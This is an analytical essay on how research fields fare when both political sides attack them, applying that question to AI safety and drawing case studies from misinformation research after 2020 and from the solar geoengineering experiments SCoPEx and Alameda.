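Borrowed arguments can persuade people who would ignore the original speaker. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* uses the term "surprising validators" for people who don't fit the usual divisions and so help groups understand each other. It suggests that more of them could reduce conflict. But unexpected allies can also help an attack. A conservative who quotes a left-wing scholar on AI hype will sound less partisan than one who quotes a Republican official.

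When critics on one side borrow arguments from the other, they mostly borrow claims about motives. A conservative who accepted the whole claim that AI safety is a distraction would have to agree that bias and surveillance should be regulated more, which many conservatives oppose. The part about AI companies spreading fear for profit is easier to borrow because it commits the speaker to very little. A field that faces this accusation from both sides may keep its budget for some time but lose its influence on policy, since legislators of either party can dismiss its witnesses as lobbyists.

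### An answer to one side confirms the other's charge

AI safety researchers can respond to the distraction claim by widening their field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project should count as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. This would put work on bias, privacy, surveillance and economic harm in the same field as work on terrorism or systems that escape control. They also want the two groups of researchers to collaborate more closely, and political discussions of AI safety to include both. They argue that funders and officials would then judge each project by how much harm it prevents, whichever community it comes from.

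*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* makes the more modest recommendation of meetings where the two communities can talk. It cites informal sessions alongside conferences in 2023 and a Stanford workshop on "sociotechnical" AI safety. It also says many people would support these efforts if they came with reasonable concessions. Some in AI ethics, for example, want people worried about extinction to admit that talking about it benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real.

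Both proposals respond to complaints from the left, and a broad definition of the field makes the right's complaint easier to make. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include misinformation, the subject House Republicans most associate with censorship. An office using this definition would have openly conflicted with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, while one that tested only for weapons would have been compatible with it.

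Researchers can instead narrow their field to preventing catastrophe. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an online essay, compares the field to an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth, then keeps posting about zoning reform. Listeners would wonder whether she believed in the asteroid. The essay acknowledges that regulating AI is unavoidably political, but argues that safety advocates should take political positions only where their central aim requires it. Its examples of "hobby politics" are housing, immigration and the Middle East. The same test would exclude most work on algorithmic bias, and critics such as Meredith Whittaker would see this as proof that safety researchers care about harm only when it reaches the powerful.

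A commenter on the essay argued for an alliance with the left, saying that safety-minded people who were "allergic to the left" ended up working for commercial AI laboratories, where they helped to speed up the race they feared. A reply objected that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, so the allies would disagree about the central claim, and added that Republicans would hold the White House until at least 2028. The two commenters disagree about which votes the field needs, and the chamber gives a rough way to think about this. If a broad definition wins over 20 left critics but loses 10 supporters, the vote ties at 50 to 50, one short of the 51 the office needs. A concession there has to gain at least 11 more votes than it loses.

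Some responses avoid the dilemma. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's list includes surveillance and the private concentration of power, which worry right-wing populists as well as the left. Some 2026 alliances formed around shared concerns like these. An office could also answer part of the censorship charge by publishing its correspondence with AI companies, without changing what its researchers study.

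### Protection by default

The defeat of the farm bill in 2013 protected food stamps, the aid programme that was the main subject of the fight, because the programme did not depend on the bill's renewal. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Stunning farm bill defeat lays bare House dysfunction*, Collin Peterson, the senior Democrat on the agriculture committee, says the vote meant they would "continue food stamps just exactly like they are". Republicans who voted no because the cuts were too small therefore got no cuts.

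In the imaginary chamber, suppose that the law now lets the office carry on, with its budget, until the chamber passes something else.

| Proposal | Left critics (30) | Supporters (40) | Right critics (30) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew an expiring budget | No | Yes | No | Fails 40–60, office closes |
| Turn the office into a regulator of present harms | Yes | No | No | Fails 30–70, office continues |
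| Bar the government from testing AI models | No | No | Yes | Fails 30–70, office continues |
| Close the office and replace it with nothing | Uncertain | No | Yes | Depends on the left critics |

Neither wing has a majority for its own replacement. This protection is weakest in the last row. If all the left critics would rather have no office than this one, 60 members can close it whatever the default is. If at least 10 of them prefer a flawed office to none, the proposal gets at most 50 votes and fails. So the default protects the office best against people who vote no out of protest or to bargain, and much less against people who sincerely want it gone.

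Many government offices fall between these two rules. American agencies often have permanent legal authority but depend on annual budgets. When Congress cannot agree on a new budget, it often passes a stopgap that continues the old one. A field that relies on a temporary programme or a president's executive order is more exposed.

Leicht thinks AI safety advocates benefit in a related way from the split between the technology right and the populists in the Republican coalition. The split slows legislation, which gives outsiders time to organise opposition, and they can sometimes use one camp to stop the other. He therefore warned safety advocates against trying to remove the technology right from government, because a populist replacement would bring the White House and Republicans in Congress closer together.

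### Opposed overseers and neutrality

If an office answers to two rival parties but serves only one, the other may close it after the next election. If each election were a coin toss and the other party always closed the office when it won, the office would last until the second election on average. An office that both parties find useful could last much longer, so its directors have an incentive to check their facts, hear every interest group and lay out options without choosing between them. The political scientist Bruce Bimber explained the neutrality of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in roughly this way.

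This only works if overseers value the advice and expect to lose power at some point. A new majority that thinks it will rule for decades, or that has its own experts, has little reason to keep a neutral adviser. Neutrality also limits which questions a field studies. An office that avoids every topic on which the parties disagree may keep its staff and budget for years but stop working on what the public most needs to know. AI safety researchers, for example, might test whether models can help with weapons but say nothing about whether companies should pause development.

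### An issue without an owner

Voters tend to trust one party more than the other on certain subjects, such as taxes or health care, a pattern political scientists call issue ownership. When an issue belongs to one party, supporters of the other have a reason to distrust it before they know anything about it. Attack from both sides may prevent this, since neither party can adopt a field that its own activists criticise, and voters can't work out what to think from party loyalty alone. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* similarly warns that "sorting", in which people's opinions line up into two opposed groups, makes conflict worse. It observes that there are people from the left and the right on both sides of the argument over uncontrollable AI.

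*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* uses climate change as a warning. The issue polarised even though saving the planet for our children sounds like something everyone could support. The essay attributes this to fossil fuel companies, which spent decades presenting climate change as a left-wing cause, and to activists, who added unrelated causes. It concludes that support from both parties is unstable and that a field has to keep recruiting champions in each. A commenter thought this too simple, because supporters of the right-wing British party Reform UK were split nearly evenly on climate action.

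Not belonging to a party protects public opinion of a field, but it weakens the field in a legislature, where no party will defend it. Which effect matters more will probably depend on whether the field needs someone to fight for it in the next budget. A field with stable funding can do without a party's support, but one that needs a new law cannot, unless it finds individual champions on both sides.

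### Radical critics

Extreme positions can make a moderate one look more reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* with two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, involving 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. Reading about the radical group increased support for the moderate one, which was described the same way to everyone. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, so participants identified with them more. Radical tactics such as destroying property caused the effect, but a radical agenda alone did not.

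Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The study had no control group, so other news that week may have contributed, but the result is consistent with the experiments.

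These results apply only indirectly to a field under attack, because the radicals in both studies were on the same side as the moderates. For AI safety, the closest equivalent is protesters who blockade a data centre and make researchers who ask for safety tests look mild. The experiments also give little support to Jordan Schachtel's fear that demands for a total halt make content rules look moderate, because such a demand is a radical agenda, and radical agendas alone had no effect.

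Critics on opposite sides could protect a field by making it look moderate. An official who hears one person demand that the government abolish AI testing, and another that it ban large models, may see the testing office as a sensible compromise. Itamar Simonson (1989) found something like this among shoppers, who chose a product more often when it was the middle option. It is much less certain that legislators judge research fields this way, and a critic who calls the field dishonest does not make it look moderate.

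### "Attacked from both sides, so we must be fair"

Journalists and officials often defend themselves by pointing out that both sides criticise them. The best-known reason for doubting this defence comes from *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), by Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They showed Stanford students with pro-Israeli, pro-Arab or neutral views the same American television news reports about the 1982 massacre of Palestinian refugees at Sabra and Shatila in Beirut. Pro-Arab students thought that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students thought that 16% were favourable and 57% unfavourable. Both groups thought that the reports would turn neutral viewers against their side.

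If committed people on both sides see the same report as hostile, both sides are likely to complain whether the report is good or bad, so their complaints are weak evidence of its quality. The students in the study watched news about a subject they cared about deeply, and a research paper on AI may provoke weaker reactions. But most of the critics who write essays and hold hearings about AI safety also have firm views.

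Bayes' rule shows how little such complaints should change our minds. Suppose that we start with a 50% belief that a field is fair. Suppose also that a fair field has a 0.8 probability of attack from both sides, and a flawed field 0.6. The second figure is high because partisans also attack flawed work from both directions, and may have better reasons to. After we see the two-sided attack, the probability that the field is fair is:

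(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 0.57

Belief in the field's fairness rises from 50% to 57%. It would stay at 50% if a flawed field were just as likely to attract attack from both sides, and fall to 43% if the two likelihoods were swapped. These numbers are invented, and people who know a field well could argue for others. Anyone who uses the saying as proof of fairness has to assume that flawed fields seldom attract attack from both sides, and the hostile media study makes that hard to believe.

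The content of the complaints is more informative than their number. When the left says that a field ignores bias and the right says that it is obsessed with bias, at least one of them is exaggerating. When both say that companies have too much influence over the field, the complaint deserves more attention, though less if the critics borrowed it from each other. A field can also be wrong even if its position is halfway between those of its critics. If researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, that figure isn't supported by one critic saying the chance is zero and another saying the researchers should have spoken up sooner.

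### What each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms make different predictions, so they can be compared with the history of fields that have faced criticism from both sides.

| Mechanism | Effect on the field | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Ends against the middle | Weakens | A budget or renewal fails with votes from both wings, whose members give opposite reasons |
| No party defends the field | Weakens | Politicians attack it at no cost, and few in either party spend effort on saving it |
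| Borrowed arguments | Weakens | Critics on one side repeat the other's charges but propose a different remedy |
| Answering one side | Weakens | The field changes its name or scope, and criticism from the other side then grows |
| Continuation by default | Protects | Rival plans to replace the field fail, and it keeps its old money and remit |
| Opposed overseers | Protects | The office avoids taking sides and keeps support in both parties, at least until one gains lasting control |
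| No party owns the issue | Protects | Voters of the two parties hold similar views of the field while they divide over neighbouring issues |
| Radical critics | Protects | Support for the field rises after its critics adopt more extreme tactics or demands |

Several of these can happen to the same field at once, and a field may keep its budget through one while losing control over which questions it studies through another. It is also easy to blame both sides for something one side did alone. If one party had enough votes to close an office by itself, criticism from the other party did not change the result. Roll calls, the dates of each attack and the law under which the office operated are therefore better evidence of who was responsible than the volume of criticism.

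## What happened to misinformation research?

Misinformation research is the study of false or misleading information, how it spreads and how to correct it. Psychologists test, for example, why people start to believe a claim after hearing it several times, while computer scientists track rumours across social media. The field expanded after the 2016 American election, when many people blamed false stories online for the result. Indicator, a publication about online deception, counted 419 grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2015–2024 that used the words "misinformation" or "disinformation" (false information spread on purpose), compared with 50 in the decade before. Some of that rise is probably due to applicants adopting fashionable words.

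Misinformation research, like AI safety, has had critics on both sides. The right accused it of censorship, while writers on the left and some of its own researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger. These attacks started earlier than the ones on AI safety, so much of the damage is already visible.

### The Election Integrity Partnership

The field's political trouble began largely with the Election Integrity Partnership, founded on 26 July 2020, 100 days before the presidential election. Its founders were the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of social media; the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public; the analysis company Graphika; and a research lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. They wanted to exchange information in real time with election officials, government agencies and social media companies. About 120 people worked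 on the project, according to the University of Washington.

*The Long Fuse*, the Election Integrity Partnership's final report of March 2021, explains the method. Staff and outside partners opened a "ticket" for each suspicious story, and analysts investigated it in stages. The analysts had also compared 15 platforms' rules on subjects such as false voting instructions and unfounded claims of fraud, so they could tell a platform when a post seemed to break its rules. Claims that undermined the election's legitimacy made up 72% of the tickets they processed.

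The Partnership said it was needed because no federal agency focused on, or had authority over, election misinformation that originated in the United States. It saw this as a "critical gap for non-governmental entities to fill". Critics could read this as an admission that private researchers were doing for the government what officials had no power to do themselves. House Republicans later accused the Partnership of helping the government to "launder" censorship, in a report that The Free Press quotes.

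The findings also concerned mainly one party. The researchers named partisan media, influencers and politicians, "including President Trump and his family", as the main repeat spreaders of false stories, and they urged platforms to impose clear consequences on accounts that repeatedly broke the rules. Any honest study of false claims about the 2020 result would have found most of them on Trump's side, since he was the one disputing it. But reporting posts and recommending penalties made it easier to describe the researchers as participants in the dispute. By the Partnership's own count, platforms labelled, removed or restricted about 35% of the links it reported, so they were not simply obeying, although that would not have helped a user whose accurate post was among the 35%.

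### Hearings and lawsuits

After Republicans won the House in 2022, they set up a subcommittee, chaired by Jim Jordan, on the "weaponization" of the federal government. Elon Musk had by then bought Twitter and given several journalists access to its internal documents, which they published as the "Twitter Files". Shellenberger (2023), one of those journalists, told the subcommittee in his second testimony, *The Censorship-Industrial Complex, Part 2*, that a network of agencies, contractors and platforms had "conspired to censor ordinary Americans and elected officials alike". Weingarten (2023) made a similar charge to another House panel, citing two lawsuits.

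In the larger suit, Missouri v. Biden, two Republican state attorneys general and several individuals claimed that officials had pressed platforms to suppress lawful posts about covid, elections and other subjects. In the other, Hines v. Stamos, activists sued the researchers directly. The inquiry and the litigation supported each other. In August 2023 Jordan and 11 other House Republicans, including Mike Johnson, who became Speaker that October, filed a brief for the plaintiffs in Missouri v. Biden. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2023) responded by letter, reminding Jordan that the courts hearing the case had a history of punishing lawyers who misrepresent facts.

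On 6 February 2024 the subcommittee subpoenaed the NSF's records within hours of publishing its report on the agency's misinformation research grants, according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024). At a hearing that day, Katelynn Richardson, a reporter for the Daily Caller News Foundation, testified that the NSF gave $750,000 to each of 12 teams in 2021, or $9 million in total, and that six of the projects received an additional $5 million in 2022 (House Judiciary Committee, *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government*, 2024). One team, at the University of Wisconsin, was building a dashboard to help journalists find and correct misinformation.

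Jordan's most damaging exhibit was a set of notes from a University of Michigan team's presentation to the NSF. The team offered its tool to platforms that wanted to hand over hard decisions by "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". At least one group of applicants therefore called its customers' work censorship, but the notes do not show that anyone used the tool to remove a post.

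Greg Lukianoff, who runs the free-speech group FIRE, extended the argument to AI at the same hearing. He warned that a panic over AI could let a few people decide which ideas and questions to permit "in the name of 'safety or alignment'". House staff published their report on AI and censorship ten months later.

On 26 June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in the larger case, by then called Murthy v. Missouri, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case. They had not shown that pressure from officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, caused the restrictions on their posts, or that it was likely to cause more. The majority also wrote that many of the trial judge's factual findings appeared to be clearly erroneous. This weakened the House inquiry's account, but the court did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment.

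### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The ruling came too late to help the Observatory. Thirteen days earlier, Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* had reported that the eight-person group was winding down after five years. Its founding director, Alex Stamos, had left in November 2023, and Stanford had not renewed research director Renée DiResta's contract. Conservative groups had sued the Observatory and its researchers three times, and Stanford had spent millions of dollars defending the cases. Jordan's committee had demanded records about students and published the students' names.

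Stanford denied that it was dismantling the Observatory. In a statement quoted by The Free Press, the group said that outside pressure had not closed it but that its founding grants would soon run out. Pressure and funding could both have contributed, because costly lawsuits give a university a reason not to replace expired grants and may deter new donors. In a statement to NPR (2024), Stamos and DiResta thanked Stanford for defending their work, blamed the attacks on "partisan House committee chairs", and said they hoped Stanford would support the remaining staff.

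The Observatory's work on child safety, its journal and its annual conference continued under another Stanford professor, but Platformer reported that the group would do no more research on elections. The institution partly survived by giving up the topic that had drawn the attack, and so lost control over its research questions. Someone who checked only whether Stanford still had a programme on online harms would miss this loss. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* (2024) called the outcome "a jarring victory for right-wing extremists". Matt Taibbi, another of the Twitter Files journalists, asked in *A Rare Win for Free Speech?* (2024) whether the win was illusory.

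The University of Washington's centre came under the same attack but kept studying election rumours in 2024, so the pressure did not make withdrawal inevitable. A university's willingness to bear the consequences seems to have mattered a good deal.

### The grant terminations of 2025

Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Musk's cost-cutting team, arrived at the NSF on Monday 14 April 2025. That Friday, three months after Trump returned to office, the agency began cancelling grants in bulk. It announced that it would not support research aimed at combating misinformation that "could be used to infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights of American citizens", as quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. "Could be used" is a low bar, because almost any method of sorting true claims from false ones could be useful to a censor. The weaker version of the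 censorship charge against AI safety also relies on what the research could be used for.

According to The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025), DOGE claimed 402 cancelled grants and $233 million in savings, and called them all "wasteful" diversity grants. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) put the value higher, at around $328 million. In a spreadsheet of the cancellations that Nextgov/FCW obtained, nearly two dozen projects dealt with disinformation, election security, the protection of computer-controlled physical systems or a cybersecurity scholarship programme, so misinformation research alone made up a small part of the cuts.

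The effect on future grants may be larger. Education Week (2025) reports that the NSF's leaders told staff to screen all new proposals for topics that don't fit the agency's priorities, and then to pause new awards. The agency's director left within a week of announcing the new policy. A researcher who loses a grant can look for another funder, but a young one who sees that the NSF doesn't welcome the subject may choose another. Eos reports that the agency ended Maddy Jalbert's two-year fellowship on ways to counter online misinformation after eight months.

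The cuts also reached people who were not obviously studying misinformation. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for teaching people about AI that she had thought "totally safe". The agency gave her no explanation, but she told Zimmer and Miller (2025) that she suspected the reason was the word "misinformation" in the grant's summary. If she is right, researchers have good reason to remove the word from their applications. Repeating Indicator's count would then show fewer grants that use it, partly because some researchers were hiding the topic rather than dropping it.

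### A field without official listeners

By 2026 the field had lost most of its influence on federal policy in the United States, and Republicans in Congress were treating similar work abroad as a threat to Americans. In February, the House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) said that European officials had used more than 100 closed-door meetings since at least 2020 to press platforms on their rules. Later that year the committee published a report on Brazil and said that Stanford had moved from enabling censorship at home to "aiding and abetting foreign censors". Giving up election research did not satisfy the Observatory's critics, as the committee was still pursuing the university about two years later.

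Critics have also used the reputation of misinformation research against other fields. David Sacks drew on it in his "Trust & Safety 2.0" attack on independent AI evaluators.

### Criticism from the left and from within

The other line of criticism was about whether the field had its facts right. In "Bad News", a September 2021 essay in *Harper's*, the journalist Joseph Bernstein described a new industry of academics, foundations and journalists that he called "Big Disinfo". He argued that its members had never agreed on a clear definition of disinformation, and that they assumed without much evidence that online falsehoods change people's minds. That assumption suited Facebook, because advertisers will pay more to a company that can supposedly swing an election. Critics of AI safety later made much the same argument about warnings of extinction.

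Academics on the left complained that the field was too narrow. Rachel Kuo and Alice Marwick proposed "critical disinformation studies" in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in 2021. They objected that researchers treated disinformation as a new problem caused by social media, and so neglected the long history of false stories that powerful Americans had used to maintain white supremacy. They wanted more research on disinformation, with a broader definition and more attention to race and power. Republicans who wanted to end the field could make little use of this proposal, except as further proof that the field's researchers were on the left.

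Sacha Altay, Manon Berriche and Alberto Acerbi, who study misinformation themselves, published the most detailed criticism, "Misinformation on Misinformation", in 2023. They identify six misconceptions about how common misinformation is and what it does. One is that falsehoods spread faster than the truth. The best-known study behind this idea compared only stories that fact-checkers had examined, so it covers contested claims and is weak evidence about ordinary news. They also warn that a share or a click is not evidence of belief, and that surveys overstate false beliefs because people who know nothing about a subject may still pick a wrong answer. They argue that misinformation often reaches people who already agree with it, so it changes behaviour less than alarmed accounts suggest.

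These are good objections to claims about the whole public, but they matter less for small groups. The Election Integrity Partnership studied how scattered stories about discarded ballots grew into the claim of a stolen election, which it says propelled the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. A false story can barely change average opinion and still lead a few thousand committed people to act. The critics have a stronger case where researchers recommended rules for everyone because of dangers that came from a few people.

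### Lee Fang's testimony

Lee Fang, a witness at the February 2024 hearing, is a documented link between the left and the Republican inquiry. Fang is a journalist who had also worked on the Twitter Files. Jordan introduced him by listing his earlier employers, including the news site ThinkProgress, *The Nation* and The Intercept, all on the left. In 2020 the columnist Jonathan Chait had described Fang as well to the left of the Democratic Party on economics and in the middle of it on race and gender.

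Fang's position in 2024 is harder to establish. Fang (2022), in a note he later added to the first post of his newsletter, dates his departure from The Intercept to March 2023. UnHerd (2024) described him as a contributing editor at the time of the hearing. The journalist Eoin Higgins argues that investors on the technology right built up the alternative media that writers such as Taibbi and Glenn Greenwald came to depend on, and so gave them reasons to please that audience. Krugman, in *Talking With Eoin Higgins*, adds that Marc Andreessen invested in Substack, which also hosts Fang's newsletter. These claims describe an incentive and are not evidence that Fang's views had changed.

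*Testimony to Congress on the Threat of Online Censorship* (Fang, 2024) reads like the work of a left-wing civil libertarian. Fang cites surveillance or censorship of Black Lives Matter activists, labour unions, environmental groups, supporters of the Palestinians and opponents of vaccine mandates, and he blames drug companies as well as the government. His best example is a *New York Times* journalist's post about a delayed vote count in Green Bay, Wisconsin. Fang reports that an anti-misinformation consortium sent an inaccurate tip about the post to the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, which lobbied Twitter to restrict the post without checking the tip, and that Twitter hid the post from most users. If his reading of the documents is right, people working against misinformation suppressed an accurate report.

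Fang relied on his own reporting in this testimony. He did not cite Bernstein or Altay, or claim that the field exaggerates the effects of falsehoods. He was therefore useful to the inquiry for his evidence and perhaps for his background, which made it harder to dismiss the hearing as a purely conservative grievance. He also asked the members to set aside partisanship, and wrote afterwards that he was disappointed by how many Democrats had used the hearing to talk about the coming election.

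He had a point about the Democrats. Stacey Plaskett, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, spent most of her opening statement on Trump's plans for a second term, and the Democrats' witness, Norman Eisen, opened on the same subject. Other Democrats did defend the researchers, though they were unlikely to win a vote in a Republican House. *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee* (2024), issued the next day by Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, accused Jordan of a year-long campaign to intimidate scientists.

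### Did the right need any help?

Criticism from the left and from within did not protect the field. It could have done so if Republicans had taken the work of Altay and colleagues as a sign that researchers were correcting their own errors, but the NSF's policy made no allowance for that. There is slightly more reason to think the criticism helped the attack. If falsehoods rarely change minds, then removing them does less good, and the harm to free speech is harder to justify. Republicans could have used this argument as it stood. But Jordan's opening statement in February 2024 relied on grant proposals, emails and the pressure that officials had put on platforms, not on any theory about how persuasive misinformation is.

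Republican control explains most of the outcome without any help from the left. Jordan needed only a House majority to issue subpoenas, and private plaintiffs could sue no matter which party was in power. The administration also didn't need Congress to vote on the grants. Representative Thomas Massie had introduced a bill to ban federal funding for disinformation research, but the administration achieved much the same result at the NSF through an agency announcement. The timing also fits. The most detailed internal criticism appeared in 2023, but the NSF canceled the grants only after the presidency changed hands.

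The NSF cancelled the diversity grants in the same week as the misinformation grants, although the left supported diversity work much more firmly than it supported misinformation research. So firmer support from the left probably would not have saved the misinformation grants either.

Criticism from the left might have made a difference only to the Observatory's private funding. Foundation staff tend to read *Harper's* and academic journals more sympathetically than House reports, and some may have concluded that the field had oversold itself. To show that this affected funding, researchers would need the donors' own records, such as a memo that cites Bernstein or Altay as a reason not to renew a grant.

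## What happened to solar geoengineering research?

Solar geoengineering research is a better test case for attack from both sides than misinformation research, because environmentalists and conservatives have each stopped or banned something. Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation management, would cool the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026) describes the main methods, which are releasing reflective particles into the stratosphere from aircraft or balloons and spraying fine sea salt from ships into low clouds to brighten them. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had an effect like the first method and cooled the world by roughly 0.5°C for about two years.

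Reflecting sunlight would leave carbon dioxide in the air, so the oceans would keep acidifying. If people relied on it for decades and then stopped abruptly, the warming it had masked would arrive quickly, a danger known as "termination shock". According to Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, scientists understand the likely effect on global temperature fairly well but are much less sure about the effects on rainfall, monsoons, farming and relations between countries. A country that lost its rain might blame whoever did the spraying.

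Most of this knowledge comes from computer models. The nonprofit SRM360 lists only 14 outdoor experiments from 2008 to 2028, including cancelled and planned ones, and researchers have completed three of them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research*.

### The fear that research weakens emission cuts

The main left-coded objection is moral hazard, the insurers' term for people's tendency to take more risks when they are insured. Critics of solar geoengineering fear that governments and oil companies will use a cheap way to cool the planet as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels, and that research makes this excuse more believable. The climate scientist Jessica Wan told O'Callaghan (2026), in *'It's extremely controversial'*, that the subject had long been "pretty taboo" for this reason.

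The argument has the same form as the claim that AI safety distracts from AI's current harms, but the link is more direct. Solar geoengineering is a substitute for cutting emissions, if a poor one, whereas preventing human extinction would not make a biased hiring program fair.

In January 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues proposed an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. Governments that joined would refuse to fund the technology's development, ban outdoor experiments, grant no patents, never deploy it, and oppose its adoption as a policy option in international bodies. Hundreds of researchers signed. They worried that people would relax their efforts to cut emissions, but they also argued that no existing institution could control the global temperature fairly, with poor countries having a real say. Evidence that people don't relax their efforts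 would not weaken this second objection.

### Experiments on moral hazard

In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz tested the argument on more than 650 people in Germany. They told only some participants about injecting particles into the stratosphere, then let everyone contribute real money towards cutting carbon emissions. The informed participants contributed more and appeared to see the technology as a threat.

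Dan Kahan and colleagues (2015) ran a similar test of attitudes with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Participants who read about geoengineering became slightly more concerned about climate change than a control group. They also split less along cultural lines over whether a climate change study was sound, perhaps because they had read about a response to warming that did not rely only on limiting industry.

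Adam Corner and Nick Pidgeon (2014) found some support for the critics. They asked a representative British sample to read an argument that geoengineering does or does not pose a moral hazard. Climate sceptics, and people who valued personal wealth and status, were more likely to say that the prospect of geoengineering would reduce their motivation to change their own behaviour. These are people's predictions about themselves, and the sceptics may have had little motivation to begin with.

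Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline (2022) used a game in which groups had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the "policymaker", decided whether to use geoengineering, and the "citizens" decided how much to contribute to other measures. Citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering, though policymakers had expected them to contribute less.

As in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on AI headlines, learning about the contested subject mostly did not make people care less about the problem it supposedly distracts from. Neither set of experiments tested the governments and companies that critics worry about most. An oil company that cites geoengineering in a campaign against a carbon tax would confirm the critics' fear even if learning about geoengineering made no one in these studies care less about climate change.

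### Harvard's balloon

The Harvard scientists David Keith and Frank Keutsch designed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, to measure how particles behave in the stratosphere. A balloon with propellers would release a plume of up to about two kilograms of a material such as chalk dust, then fly back through it with instruments. The Keutsch Group explains on its website that it chose a balloon because it hoped to watch one small volume of air for more than 24 hours, which an aircraft could not do.

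Harvard set up an outside advisory committee in 2019. The team planned a first flight for 2021 from Kiruna, in the Swedish Arctic, to test the balloon and its equipment without releasing any particles. According to the climate reporter Chelsea Harvey, the organisers said the flight raised no safety concerns for local people.

The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of northern Europe, objected in a joint letter with Swedish environmental groups in February 2021. They wrote that the technology could have catastrophic consequences and compromise the effort to reach zero emissions. They also complained that the project had arranged the flight without talking to the Saami, the Swedish government or Swedish scientists. Their objections were about where the research might lead and who had agreed to it, rather than the safety of one balloon.

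Kahn and Levien (2021) reported in Harvard's student newspaper that the team had postponed the flight at the end of March. The team never rescheduled it. By 2023 Harvard had told the committee that the project was "suspended", and in March 2024 the university announced that Keutsch was no longer pursuing it.

ETC Group (2024), which had opposed SCoPEx since 2015, called the decision to end it a victory for civil society and Indigenous organisations. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* also attributes the lack of field tests to such opposition. But Keutsch did not explain in detail why the project ended. TechYes reproduces a passage from *Nature* in which one of the project's leaders said the team had struggled with intense media attention and with the committee's calls to engage the public broadly and formally. Keith had also left for the University of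 Chicago in 2023. The Saami Council and its allies clearly stopped the Swedish flight, and they probably wore down the project.

### The test in Alameda

On 2 April 2024, University of Washington researchers began spraying tiny sea-salt particles across the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. They were testing the sprayer for research on brightening clouds and had no plan to brighten any that spring. The nonprofit SilverLining helped fund the work. In the programme's simulations, brightening 15% of the world's marine clouds would cool the Earth by about one degree Fahrenheit, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A secretive experiment released salt crystals over San Francisco Bay*.

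City officials learned the details from the news. On 4 May Alameda announced on Facebook that it had told the researchers to stop. It cited possible health concerns and said the experiment violated the museum's lease. The Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment* reports that experts working for the city then found little or no risk. All five council members still voted on 5 June to end the experiment.

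The Daily Climate's *Local officials end cloud brightening experiment in Alameda, California* reports that most experts supported the test, but environmental groups opposed it because they feared it would lead to large-scale geoengineering. The groups' opposition may have mattered less than the secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists, which favours the research, thinks the council objected to the lack of notice, not to the idea itself. The campaigners' own account, *City of Alameda puts a stop* (Hughes and Rangani, 2024), also stresses that the tests went ahead without public notice or council review.

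Researchers who expect protest have a reason to keep their plans quiet, but secrecy can lead neutral officials to side with the protesters. *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024) concludes from SCoPEx that common rules set in advance could reduce such tensions. According to E&E News' *Geoengineering gets a road map*, Talati's organisation has since helped build a platform with standard ways to review projects and disclose them to the public.

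### Chemtrails and the state bans

Opposition associated with the right grew from a different worry. About a tenth of Americans believe in "chemtrails", the false theory that the government or a hidden organisation is deliberately spraying toxic chemicals, contained in the white trails behind aircraft. People of various politics hold this belief, but Republicans have turned it into law. Hester and Segall add that some conservative legislators care more about state sovereignty, property rights and experiments without consent, concerns that don't depend on believing in chemtrails.

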